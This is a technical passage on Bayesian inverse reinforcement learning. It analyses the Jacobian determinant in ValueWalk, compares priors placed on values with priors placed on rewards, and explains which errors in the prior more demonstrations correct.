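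$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\log\det(I-\gamma P) = -\operatorname{tr}\!\big((I-\gamma P)^{-1}P\big)$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The inverse equals $I + \gamma P + \gamma^2P^2 + \dots$, so the right-hand side is minus the sum of $\gamma^{k-1}\operatorname{tr}(P^k)$ over all $k \geq 1$. Integrating from zero, where the log-determinant is zero, gives

$$\log\det(I-\gamma P) = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma^k}{k}\operatorname{tr}(P^k)$$

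Each diagonal entry of $P^k$ is the probability that an agent starting in the corresponding state will be back there after exactly $k$ steps. The determinant is therefore low if the optimal agent keeps returning to the same states, and quick returns lower it the most. Every state counts equally as a starting point, including those the expert never visited.

The formula also gives bounds. No trace is negative, so the determinant is at most 1. No trace exceeds $N$, the number of states, so the logarithm is at least $-N\sum_k \gamma^k/k = N\log(1-\gamma)$. Together,

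$$(1-\gamma)^N \;\le\; \det(I-\gamma P) \;\le\; 1$$

The determinant reaches its lower bound when the agent stays put in every state. It reaches its upper bound only if the agent never returns to any state, which requires every episode to end. Here $P$ leaves out terminal states, whose value is fixed at zero. For an 8-by-8 grid at a discount of 0.9, the bounds are $10^{-64}$ and 1.

If both the transitions and the policy are deterministic, the agent eventually enters a loop from any state, unless the episode ends first. A loop of $\ell$ states adds $\ell$ to the trace when $k$ is a multiple of $\ell$, and nothing otherwise. Summing the series shows that the loop multiplies the determinant by $1-\gamma^\ell$. States that only lead into a loop, or to the end of an episode, contribute a factor of 1. At a discount of 0.9, staying in one state forever contributes a factor of 0.1, a loop of two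 states 0.19, and a loop of ten states 0.65.

These factors arise because rewards accumulate when an agent keeps returning to the same state. In the single room, an agent that stays forever collects $R$ at every step, so a range of rewards corresponds to a range of Q-values ten times as wide. If the agent passes through a state only once, changing that state's reward by 1 changes its value by 1.

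### The two rooms and a factor of 19

The two rooms have four possible greedy policies. Always staying put creates two loops of one state each, so the determinant is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Two of the policies go to one room and stay there, which creates a single loop of one state and a determinant of 0.1. Always moving creates a loop of two states, with a determinant of 0.19.

Each policy is greedy in its own region of the space of Q-functions, and the determinant is constant within a region. Leaving out the determinant therefore divides the unnormalised probability of "stay in both" by 0.01 and that of "always move" by 0.19, which makes the odds of "stay in both" against "always move" 19 times too high. This holds for a reward prior of any shape. It also holds for the posterior, because the likelihood of a given Q-function is the same whether or not the prior includes the determinant.

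How much this matters depends on the odds before the error. Suppose the prior treats the four rewards as independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance. The probability that each policy is optimal is then:

| Optimal policy | Determinant | Correct prior probability | Probability without the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in both rooms | 0.01 | 2.4% | 22.1% |
| Go to A and stay | 0.1 | 33.6% | 31.5% |
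| Go to B and stay | 0.1 | 33.6% | 31.5% |
| Always move | 0.19 | 30.4% | 15.0% |

Under the correct prior, staying in both rooms is rarely optimal, because the rewards for staying in A and in B would have to be nearly equal. Otherwise, the difference accumulates over time, and moving once to the better room is optimal. In the space of Q-functions, this narrow range of rewards expands into a region as large as that of any other policy. A sampler without the determinant weights these rewards as if their range were also that large in reward space.

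Omitting the determinant is equivalent to replacing the intended reward prior $p_R(R)$ with one proportional to $p_R(R)/\det(I-\gamma P)$. This favours rewards for which the optimal agent stays in one place over those for which it keeps moving or reaches a terminal state. It doesn't change the relative probability of two rewards with the same greedy policy, such as a reward and a potential-shaped version of it.

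The distortion increases with the discount factor. For the same two policies, it is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 3 at a discount of 0.5 and 199 at 0.99. Randomness in the environment reduces it. If staying and moving each have the opposite effect 10% of the time, the determinants at a discount of 0.9 are 0.028 for the policy that tries to stay and 0.172 for the one that tries to move. The distortion falls from 19 to about 6.

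### Leaving the determinant out in practice

Bajgar and colleagues include the determinant in ValueWalk's algorithm for finite state spaces, but report that leaving it out did not significantly change their samples. They give no figures for this comparison. The formula suggests when leaving out the determinant should matter, though the reasoning below has no measurements behind it.

The determinant can't affect the samples if nearly all of them have the same greedy policy, because it then has the same value at almost every point the chain visits and cancels when the sampler compares a proposal with the current point. It also matters little if episodes end without the agent returning to earlier states, since the determinant is then close to 1 under every plausible policy.

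The gridworld in the ValueWalk experiments was favourable on both counts. It had nine states and a terminal goal in one corner, and the learner saw 50 steps of demonstrations. With that much data on so few states, there is little doubt about the best action along the expert's route. The data also indirectly constrain the rewards in the other states. If one of them had a reward high enough to make looping there better than finishing, the expert would probably have gone there instead.

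In this gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues also compared ValueWalk's rewards with those from PolicyWalk and found no statistically significant difference for any of the nine states. PolicyWalk samples rewards directly, so its results don't depend on the determinant. Repeating the comparison with the determinant left out of ValueWalk, in an environment where several policies remain plausible, would directly test the remark.

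The omission is more likely to matter when there are few demonstrations, the discount factor is high and the agent can stay in place. All three were true of the 8-by-8 gridworlds that Bajgar and colleagues later used to test their variational method. The discount factor was 0.9, and the learner saw five demonstrations of at most five steps, which cover no more than 25 of the 64 states. There were terminal states, but the optimal policy sometimes avoided them and stayed forever in another state with a positive reward. Far from the demonstrations, the posterior remains close to the prior, so it includes policies that settle in many different places. Without random slips, a policy that settles in one of three squares, depending on where the agent starts, has a determinant of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for a policy that always settles in the same square.

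That study judged the variational method against ValueWalk samples as the ground truth, so an error in the prior would also make the ground truth wrong. Such an error could also matter in active learning, which begins with little data and uses the early posteriors to choose the next demonstration. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used ValueWalk in an environment with a different random reward in every state. More demonstrations correct the error only insofar as they rule out the competing policies.

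For problems of this size, omitting the determinant saves little time, since calculating it for a 64-by-64 matrix takes a fraction of a millisecond. Computing it becomes a serious obstacle with many thousands of states. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a program can store the determinant and recalculate it only when the optimal policy changes. This works for a greedy policy, but the probabilities in a softmax policy change whenever the Q-values do.

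### Where the formula is exact

The derivation treated the policy as fixed while differentiating the rewards. Whether this is correct depends on how the operator values the next state.

For the maximum, the formula is exact except at ties, where two actions share the highest Q-value. Stan's manual requires the map to be differentiable everywhere, but the operator is not differentiable at a tie because its slope changes abruptly there. Ties have no volume in the space of Q-functions, so they have zero probability under any density. We can therefore apply the formula separately in each region bounded by ties and add up the results. Gargiani and colleagues show that at a tie there are several candidate matrices of the form $I - \gamma P$, all invertible.

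With state-only rewards, some actions tie whatever the state values are. For example, two actions that both push the agent into the corner of a grid have the same effect. These ties are harmless because both actions give the same row of $P$.

The formula is also exact for the soft value, even though the policy now changes smoothly with the Q-values. Differentiating the logarithm of the summed exponentials gives

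$$\frac{\partial}{\partial Q(s,a)}\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')} = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}} = \pi(a|s)$$

This derivative is the probability of action $a$ under the softmax policy, as the formula requires. Asadi and Littman obtain the same derivative for mellowmax.

In the soft version, the determinant varies gradually because the policy changes smoothly with the Q-values. If staying has a Q-value 1 higher than moving in both rooms, the agent stays 73.1% of the time and the determinant is 0.058. If moving is better by 1 in both rooms, the determinant is 0.142. The ratio is 2.4 instead of 19, because in both cases the agent often takes the action with the lower Q-value. As the gap between the Q-values grows, the ratio approaches 19.

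The soft determinant still depends on the Q-function only through the policy, so a reward and all its shaped versions have the same determinant. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows that one of these versions is the log-policy, $\log\pi(a|s)$.

The formula is only approximate if the operator averages the next Q-values using Boltzmann probabilities. If $V(s)$ is this average, its derivative is

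$$\frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial Q(s,a)} = \pi(a|s)\,\big(1 + \beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$$

Raising an action's Q-value raises the average directly and also shifts probability towards that action. This shift produces the extra term with $\beta$, which the formula leaves out. With this term, the derivatives for a state still sum to 1, but some can exceed 1 and others can be negative. They can no longer be treated as probabilities, so the proof that the determinant is positive fails.

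This affects one version of ValueWalk. Bajgar and colleagues present the algorithm with a greedy policy, but in practice they replace it with a softmax approximation because HMC needs a smooth density. They weight the next Q-values with this approximation and still use the determinant $\det(I-\gamma\bar P)$. Their proof that the rewards follow the correct posterior also treats $\bar P$ as constant when differentiating, which is valid for the greedy policy but only approximate for the softmax one.

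With two actions, the missing term changes the derivative for the better action by at most 0.224. The change is largest when $\beta$ times the gap between the Q-values is about 1.5. Increasing $\beta$ narrows the range of gaps where the term is noticeable, but doesn't reduce the maximum change. With a large $\beta$, leaving out the term therefore gives nearly correct results unless many plausible Q-functions assign the two actions nearly equal values.

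The error can be severe when the discount factor is high and $\beta$ is low. In the earlier example of a room with a discount factor of 0.98 and $\beta = 1$, a reward of 0.2836 for staying had three possible Q-values. At the Q-value of 1.00, the true slope of the reward is 0.09, but the formula gives 0.28. At 1.85, the true slope is −0.06, but the formula gives 0.15, which has the wrong sign. At 14.18, both slopes are 0.02.

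Even with the true slope, the change-of-variables formula would count the reward three times, because it would assign the reward's full prior density to each of its three Q-values. The soft value with the same $\beta$ is smooth, gives each reward exactly one Q-function and makes the determinant exact. The rewards it recovers are lower than those from the maximum by at most $\gamma(\log n)/\beta$.

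## Priors placed directly on values

A sampler that moves through Q-values needs the determinant only if its prior is a distribution over rewards. Some methods place the prior directly on values or Q-values, so they don't need the determinant. Such a prior still implies a distribution over rewards, because the inverse Bellman operator turns each value function into a reward function. This reward prior can be far from neutral even if the prior over values looks neutral.

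### What independent values imply about rewards

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, the agent follows a fixed policy, moves always succeed and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward in state $s$ is then $V(s) - 0.9\,V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose also that the prior gives every state an independent normal value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If the agent stays in a state, $s'$ is the same state and the reward is $0.1\,V(s)$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent passes through, the reward combines two independent values, so its variance is $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$ and its standard deviation is 1.35. The standard deviation of the reward under this prior is therefore 13 times as large in states the agent passes through as in states where it stays. At a discount factor of 0.99, the ratio is 141.

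Successive rewards are also negatively correlated. On a path through $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, a higher value at $s_2$ lowers the first reward and raises the second. The covariance is −0.9 and the correlation is $-0.9/1.81$, or about −0.5, so a high reward tends to follow a low one. If the agent alternates between two states, the correlation is −0.99.

With Q-values, the maximum also shifts the average reward. Suppose each state has four actions, and all Q-values are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of four such values is 1.03 on average, so an action that continues the episode has a mean reward of $0 - 0.9 \times 1.03 = -0.93$. An action that ends the episode has no next state, so its mean reward is 0. Although this prior is symmetric around zero in the Q-values, the reward for an action that leads to a different state is negative with a probability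 of about 78%.

The shift in mean reward grows with the number of actions, from −0.51 for two to −1.38 for ten, and is proportional to the standard deviation of the Q-values. With four actions, a prior mean of about 9.3 for all Q-values would bring the mean reward back to zero.

The reverse calculation starts from independent rewards with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If the agent stays in one state, the value is ten times the reward, so its standard deviation is 10. On a long path that never revisits a state, the value is a discounted sum of different rewards, with variance $1/(1-0.81) = 5.26$ and standard deviation 2.3. Neighbouring values on this path have a correlation of 0.9 because they share nearly all their later rewards.

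| Behaviour under the fixed policy | Standard deviation of the reward, if values are independent | Standard deviation of the value, if rewards are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in one state | 0.1 | 10 |
| Alternates between two states | 1.35 | 7.1 |
| Goes round a loop of ten states | 1.35 | 3.3 |
| Follows a long path without returns | 1.35 | 2.3 |

A reward of 1 for staying is unremarkable under the independent reward prior, but under the independent value prior it requires a value of 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean.

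### A Gaussian prior on the optimal value function

Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012), in *Bayesian learning of noisy Markov decision processes*, use a prior of this kind to learn from a person's actions and predict the next ones. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the transition probabilities are known. In state $s_t$, the expert chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \Big\{ \sum_{s'} p(s'|s_t,a)\,V(s') + \varepsilon_t(a) \Big\}$$

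where $V$ is the optimal value function and the $\varepsilon_t(a)$ are independent normal errors with variance 1. The current reward doesn't appear because it is the same for every action.

Gumbel errors would give the Boltzmann likelihood. The normal errors behave similarly. If two actions have expected next values that differ by 1, the expert picks the better one 76% of the time, compared with 73% for a Boltzmann expert with $\beta = 1$. But with more than two actions, the choice probability under normal errors is an integral with no simple formula.

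The choice rule also omits the discount factor, which would only rescale the values relative to the errors. The demonstrations therefore give the same posterior over $V$ for any discount factor, but the rewards computed from that posterior differ. If the expert stays in a state with a value of 5, the reward there is 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.99.

Singh and colleagues point out that $V$ and the discount factor together determine the reward, so inferring $V$ also implicitly infers the reward. They use the Bellman equation with a maximum, which fits their first interpretation of the errors as slips by an expert whose plan is optimal. In their second interpretation, the errors are private bonuses, as in dynamic discrete choice. $V$ then includes the average gain from choosing actions with high bonuses, and the inverse operator would need a Gaussian counterpart of the soft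 value.

Adding a constant to all values leaves the likelihood unchanged, as does multiplying the values and the errors by the same factor. Fixing the error variance at 1 rules out this rescaling. To rule out the shift, the prior takes an independent normal draw with mean zero and variance $\kappa$ for each state, then subtracts the average of the draws so that the values always sum to zero. This prior treats all states alike and is conjugate, meaning that normally distributed data give a normal posterior.

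The constraint requires the optimal return, averaged over all starting states, to be zero. This excludes any reward function that is positive everywhere. If episodes never end, the constraint rules out no optimal behaviour, because subtracting a constant from every reward gives a reward function that satisfies the constraint and has the same optimal behaviour.

The variance has larger consequences. Singh and colleagues mostly use $\kappa = 2500$, a standard deviation of 50. This prior is quite informative about the expert, although they describe it as relatively uninformative. If two actions lead with certainty to different states, it gives a 96% probability that the expert picks the better action at least 99% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.9, it also implies rewards with a standard deviation of about 67 in states the expert passes through and about 5 in states where it stays.

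### The sampler and its shift and scale moves

To avoid the integral, the sampler treats the expert's noisy scores as additional unknowns. The score of an action is the expected next value plus the error, and the expert takes the action with the highest score. The basic algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current values, draw scores for every observed decision, subject to the condition that the chosen action has the highest score.
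2. Given the scores, draw new values. The scores are a linear function of the values plus normal errors, with the transition probabilities as coefficients, so this is a linear regression with a normal posterior.

This is a Gibbs sampler, an MCMC method that redraws one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed, and it never solves a planning problem.

Its weakness is that it can explore the posterior slowly. New scores stay close to those predicted by the current values, and new values stay close to those that fit the scores, so each round moves the values only a little. The posterior may spread over tens of units because the demonstrations reveal only which score was highest.

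Singh and colleagues add a step in which the sampler adds the same random constant to every score and multiplies all the scores by the same random positive factor. Neither change affects which action has the highest score, so the new scores are still consistent with every decision. The sampler then redraws the values, the constant and the factor jointly, which again requires only standard distributions. A single round can now rescale the whole value function, though it requires drawing a few extra numbers.

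Singh and colleagues prove that the added step leaves the correct distribution unchanged. Earlier theory guarantees that such a step never makes the estimates less precise, as long as the scores in step 1 are exact draws. Their program uses Metropolis–Hastings for step 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the evidence for the improvement comes from experiments.

The first test had seven states, three actions and 20 observed decisions. Adding the shift and scale moves reduced the correlation between successive samples. With 50 decisions and a prior of unlimited variance, the basic sampler failed. Its samples for the seventh state averaged −3.56 over the second half of the run, while versions with the shift, the scale change or both all gave a posterior mean of about −8.4. They did so even though they started with every value at 100, much farther from the answer than the basic sampler's starting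 point of 10. The shift appeared to help more than the scale change.

### Learning to play like a particular Tetris player

Singh and colleagues used a Tetris board of 300 squares, which has far too many configurations to give each its own value. They therefore wrote the value of a board as a weighted sum of three features: the height of the highest occupied square, the number of holes beneath occupied squares, and the sum of the squared height differences between neighbouring columns. The weights had independent normal priors with variance 2,500. No change in the weights adds a constant to every board's value, so the sampler needed only the scale move.

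They first simulated three players with known weights. A player with weights of −3, −15 and −1 kept the stack low, one with weights of 0, 5 and 0 enclosed many holes, and one with weights of −20, 0 and 1 tended to build towers. They inferred each player's weights from up to 100 moves and used them to predict 400 others. The predictions improved when more moves were used for inference. A program that imitated the first player from 100 moves kept the game going for 250 moves in 80 of 100 trials. The original player had lasted all 500 moves of the recording.

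Singh and colleagues then applied the method to a human player and concluded that three features could capture significant information about how the person played. In another experiment, a person had 10, 5, 3 or 1 seconds to place each of 100 blocks, and made 100, 72, 55 and 17 decisions in time. More decisions gave a narrower posterior, but its peaks moved between the 10-second and 5-second games. They attribute this shift to the 28 missing decisions. The person may also have played differently in a hurry. Because the model fixes the size of the errors, more erratic play appears as weights closer to zero.

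In these experiments, Singh and colleagues test predictions of actions but never calculate the players' rewards. The implied rewards would be strange, because a helpful block can produce a lower reward than an awkward one. Suppose the first player faces a board with a height of 3, one hole and squared differences that sum to 5. The features describe only the board, so its value is $-9 - 15 - 5 = -29$ whichever block comes next. If the block is awkward and the best placement leads to another board worth −29, the implied reward at a discount factor of 0.9 is $-29 + 26.1 = -2.9$. If the block lets the player remove the hole, the best next board is worth −14 and the implied reward is $-29 + 12.6 = -16.4$.

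The inferred reward is lower when a useful block arrives, which does not match what Tetris players prefer. The three features cannot represent the value of having a useful block, so the reward has to offset the better prospects the block brings. A value function can therefore predict moves well and still give a misleading reward.

### Gaussian processes and the same linear map

Priors on values are more common in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards and estimates values from them. Engel, Mannor and Meir introduced Gaussian process temporal-difference learning for this in 2003. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of states are jointly normal. A kernel $k(s,s')$ specifies their covariances, so similar states can have similar values.

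*Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Using Gaussian Process* (2018) models each observed reward as $V(s_i) - \gamma V(s_{i+1})$ plus noise. For a whole path of observations, this becomes $r = HV + \text{noise}$. Each row of the matrix $H$ belongs to one step and has only two nonzero entries, 1 for the value at that step and $-\gamma$ for the value at the next. Multiplying by $H$ therefore applies the fixed-policy inverse Bellman operator along the path. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) writes the same model for Q-values. Since the map is linear, a normal prior on the values and normal noise give a normal posterior, whose mean and variance the learner can calculate directly. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the variance measures how accurate the value estimates are.

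If the values have covariance matrix $K$, the reward prior they induce without noise has covariance $HKH^\top$. For independent values of unit variance and a discount factor of 0.9, this matrix has 1.81 on the diagonal and −0.9 next to it, as calculated earlier. If the unit-variance values instead have correlation $0.9^k$ between states $k$ steps apart on the path, the rewards are uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Choosing this kernel requires knowing the path in advance, which is reasonable when evaluating a given policy, but in inverse reinforcement learning the optimal path depends on the unknown reward.

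*Robust and Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning Using An Ensemble of Gaussian Processes* (Lu and Giannakis, 2021) reduces the method's computation by approximating the kernel with random features. It also weights several kernels according to the data, so the user doesn't have to choose one in advance.

Engel and colleagues' treatment of noise is more questionable. They assume that returns from different states vary independently around their values, which gives the noise a covariance of $\sigma^2HH^\top$. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) cites this as an example of an invalid assumption. Returns from successive states on a path share nearly all their rewards, so they can hardly vary independently.

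The model treats both values in the equation as unknown. Many other Bayesian methods instead insert a current estimate for the next value and treat the reward plus this discounted estimate as a noisy measurement of the Q-value. In *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) argue that these methods infer a posterior over Bellman operators, not over value functions.

### A prior on optimal Q-values when rewards are visible

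Guo and colleagues extend the approach from a fixed policy to optimal behaviour. They give every Q-value an independent normal prior and require each observed reward to equal $Q(s,a)$ minus the expected largest Q-value in the next state. This difference is the optimal inverse Bellman operator at a discount factor of 1, in environments with a terminal state. If the rewards are deterministic, the equations hold exactly and the posterior has no width in some directions, which makes it hard to sample. They therefore add artificial normal noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ and gradually reduce $\varepsilon$.

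The maximum breaks the conjugacy, but only at the boundaries between greedy policies. Guo and colleagues prove that the posterior consists of pieces of normal distributions, one for each choice of greedy actions in the possible next states. Four actions and ten such states give about a million pieces. Guo and colleagues therefore use sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples through a series of increasingly exact posteriors, with HMC steps in between.

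In one of their examples without discounting, staying in a single room and leaving it each earn −1, so the correct Q-values are −2 for staying and −1 for leaving. Observing only the reward for staying establishes that leaving is worth 1 more than staying, but the prior alone determines the level of both values.

Whenever staying has the higher Q-value, its implied reward is $Q(\text{stay}) - Q(\text{stay}) = 0$, however large that Q-value is. Under independent, identical normal priors, this happens half the time, so the induced reward prior for staying puts half its probability on exactly zero. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the observed reward of −1 is only half a standard deviation from zero, so the likelihood barely penalises these Q-functions. The posterior therefore extends to very high Q-values for staying, even when the learner has observed both rewards. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the difference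 is ten standard deviations and the problem almost disappears.

Guo and colleagues would prefer to exclude such Q-functions from the start. They show that if every step is known to have a negative reward, the prior should cover exactly the Q-functions whose implied rewards are all below some negative number. This prior translates a belief about rewards into Q-values. The resulting region is awkward to sample with MCMC, so they suggest requiring only that the Q-values themselves be below that number. This simpler rule still admits Q-values of −1 for staying and −2 for leaving, which imply a reward of zero for staying. Guo and colleagues call the design of suitable priors an open problem.

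Another example has no discounting and two routes of two steps each, and the learner has observed all four rewards. One route gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the other gives 0 and then 1.4. The prior pulls every Q-value towards zero, so it acts like a discount factor. In the posterior, the second reward on each route has only $1/(1+k)$ times the weight of the first, where $k$ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. At $k = 0.5$, this weight is two-thirds, and the first route ranks higher under the posterior although the second has the larger total reward.

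With small enough noise, the method explores well. Guo and colleagues tested it on Deep Sea, where a diver descends a grid one row at a time and reaches a treasure only by moving right at every step, with a small penalty for each move right. The number of episodes needed to learn this grew roughly as the depth to the power of 3.4, compared with 6.8 for a standard method that infers a model of the environment and plans in it. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the number of episodes by about 11 instead of 111. The comparison used five random seeds, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because the new method also treats the transition for a state-action pair as known after one visit. The standard method had to infer the transition, though Guo and colleagues counted each of its observations ten times to speed up learning.

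### When a value prior is appropriate

A value prior suits a learner that only needs to predict actions in the same environment. The predictions depend on the values, so an odd reward does no harm if nobody uses it. In some domains, people also know more about values than about rewards. Chess players, for example, judge a position by counting pieces, with a queen worth about nine pawns, although the rules reward only the result.

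In most uses of inverse reinforcement learning, people have beliefs about rewards. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the reward prior as the way to add domain knowledge, though it then assumes a uniform prior. Ramachandran and Amir meant their Gaussian and Laplace priors to express the belief that most states have rewards near zero. A prior under which values are independent with unit variance contradicts this belief. At a discount factor of 0.9, the reward of a state the agent passes through has only a 6% chance of being within 0.1 of zero, compared with 68% for a state where the agent stays.

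A reward prior also remains meaningful when the environment changes. Suppose an expert gives demonstrations in two buildings with the same rewards. One room is a corridor in the first building but a dead end in the second, where the expert has to stay. The same independent value prior would give this room's reward a standard deviation of 1.35 in the first building and 0.1 in the second. A learner needs a single prior over the rewards to combine the two sets of demonstrations consistently.

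Anyone who prefers a value prior for its convenience can check beforehand what rewards it implies by drawing a few thousand value functions from it, applying the inverse operator to each and plotting a histogram of the resulting rewards. The same check works for priors over neural network weights, where a formula for the implied rewards is rarely available. It is most useful for the aspects of the reward that demonstrations leave undetermined, because the data will not correct the prior there.

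## Which errors in the prior disappear with more data

Demonstrations show how the expert acts, so enough of them will correct a poor prior over policies. But they carry no information about the overall level of the Q-values in a state. Beliefs about that level therefore come from the prior, and errors in them can remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees.

### Splitting the reward into a policy part and a value part

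Under the Boltzmann likelihood, the probability of an action depends only on the differences between the Q-values in its state. Adding a constant to all of them multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. For a soft-optimal expert with $\beta = 1$, the log-probability of an action is its Q-value minus the soft value of the state. Substituting this into the inverse soft Bellman operator gives

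$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

The log-probability is the policy part of the reward, and the other two terms are the value part. In the two rooms, the split looks like this:

| Room and action | Log-probability | Value of the room | Minus discounted next value | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.313 | 10.313 | −9.282 | 0.718 |
| A, move | −1.313 | 10.313 | −8.382 | 0.618 |
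| B, stay | −1.313 | 9.313 | −8.382 | −0.382 |
| B, move | −0.313 | 9.313 | −9.282 | −0.282 |

Demonstrations determine the policy but not the state values. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both. With $N$ states and $n$ actions there are $Nn$ rewards, but the policy provides only $N(n-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining $N$ numbers are the state values.

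The optimal version of the operator splits in the same way. Its policy part is how far an action's Q-value falls below the highest Q-value in that state, which a Boltzmann policy with known $\beta$ also determines.

Raising the values by $\Phi(s)$ raises the reward by $\Phi(s)$ minus the discounted expected $\Phi$ of the next state. This is potential shaping with the sign of $\Phi$ reversed. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) as a way for designers to speed up training without changing the optimal policy. Because the optimal policy stays the same, anyone inferring the reward from behaviour can't detect the shaping.

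### Two rewards for the same behaviour

Suppose we add 2 to both Q-values in room B of the two-room example, so that staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 11. A Boltzmann expert with $\beta = 1$ still leaves B 73.1% of the time, and every possible record of behaviour has the same likelihood as before. But the optimal version of the operator now gives rewards of 1, −0.9, 0.1 and 2, instead of 1, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.

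If the prior treats the rewards as independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their density depends on the sum of their squares. The sum is 1.82 for the original rewards and 5.82 for the new ones, so the prior density of the original rewards is higher by a factor of $e^{(5.82-1.82)/2}$, or about 7.4. The determinant doesn't affect this comparison, because the greedy policy is the same. If the prior instead treats the Q-values as independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the sums of squared Q-values are 326 and 402, and the factor is $e^{76/200}$, or about 1.5. Demonstrations from this environment don't change either factor.

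Suppose a learner has watched the expert for so long that it knows the better action beats the other by exactly 1 in each room. Under either prior, the posterior is then normal, with these means and standard deviations:

| Reward | Original | Posterior from independent rewards | Posterior from independent Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | 0.52 ± 0.50 | 0.05 ± 0.71 |
| A, move | 0.9 | −0.03 ± 0.87 | −0.95 ± 9.5 |
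| B, stay | −0.1 | −0.52 ± 0.50 | −0.95 ± 0.71 |
| B, move | 0 | 0.03 ± 0.87 | 0.05 ± 9.5 |

Under the reward prior, even unlimited demonstrations reduce the standard deviation of the reward for moving only from 1 to 0.87. The variances of the four rewards then add up to 2, half their original total. With $N$ states, $n$ actions per state, and independent rewards of equal variance, $1/n$ of the total variance always remains, because the demonstrations don't determine $N$ of the $Nn$ directions in reward space.

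The same happens in any statistical model where the data depend on only some of the unknowns. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) gives the example of an HIV study that took blood from 787 people and found 52 positive and 699 negative results, with 36 results missing. Under a neutral prior, the share of positives among the missing results is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 both before and after the study. In general, once we fix the unknowns that the data depend on, the data don't change the distribution of the others. For rewards, this means demonstrations never change the distribution of the values given the policy.

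Beliefs about the values can still shift indirectly. A room's value is the larger of its two Q-values. Under the prior with independent Q-values, the expected value of a room is 5.6 before any demonstrations, and it drops to 0.5 when the learner finds out that the two Q-values differ by only 1. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, describe how data can inform beliefs about an unidentified parameter through its connection to an identified one. This connection comes from the prior, so a different prior would give a different shift.

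If a hard limit keeps every reward between −1 and 1, the second set of rewards is impossible, because moving from B would earn 2. With the value of A held at 10, the value of B must be between 8.89 and 10. Under a uniform prior, all values in that range are equally likely, and the demonstrations don't change that.

Demonstrations can also favour one prior as a whole over another. Gustafson shows that, as data accumulate, the factor in favour of one prior approaches the ratio of the densities the two priors gave to the identified unknowns. In the two rooms, unlimited demonstrations favour the reward prior by a factor of about 57, because Q-values with a standard deviation of 10 would rarely differ by as little as 1. With a standard deviation of 1, the factor is 0.93, so the demonstrations hardly distinguish the two priors, even though the priors still lead to different conclusions about the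 values.

### Errors that fade and errors that stay

The consequences for the change of variables follow from four premises:

- The likelihood depends on the reward only through the expert's policy.
- A policy and a set of state values together determine the reward, so any prior consists of a distribution over policies and a distribution over values given the policy.
- The determinant depends only on the policy.
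- As demonstrations accumulate, they determine the policy.

Leaving out the determinant gives some policies too much weight, but it doesn't change the distribution of values given each policy. This error disappears once the demonstrations have ruled out all but one policy, because the weights no longer matter. If the prior has the wrong distribution of values given the policy, more demonstrations don't reduce the error.

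In the two-room example, leaving out the determinant made "stay in both" 19 times too likely relative to "always move". Suppose the expert prefers to move, by a Q-value difference of 1 in both rooms, and the alternative is an equally strong preference for staying. With $\beta = 1$, each observed decision typically multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 1.6, so six or seven decisions outweigh the error. If the difference is only 0.1, outweighing the error takes nearly 600 decisions.

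ValueWalk's softmax version uses an approximate determinant. The discrepancy between the approximate and exact expressions also fades as the differences between Q-values within a state become known, because both expressions depend only on those differences.

Errors about the size of a large difference in Q-values fade very slowly. If the better action's Q-value is higher by 10 and $\beta = 1$, the expert chooses the worse one about once in 22,000 decisions. In a realistic record, this is indistinguishable from a difference of 20. If the expert never makes mistakes, such errors don't fade at all. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that a perfectly optimal policy reveals which actions are best but not by how much.

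Demonstrations do not determine the policy in states the expert never visits. A Boltzmann expert eventually tries every action, so unlimited demonstrations would cover every reachable state, but real records are short. In unvisited states, the policy remains uncertain, and the effect of a missing determinant persists along with errors in the values. The expert's choice not to enter these states is indirect evidence, but it constrains only the sum of the reward for entering and the value inside, not each one separately.

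### Imitation and changed environments

The remaining uncertainty does not affect a learner that only imitates the expert in the original environment. Both priors in the table above lead to the same behaviour there, although their rewards differ considerably.

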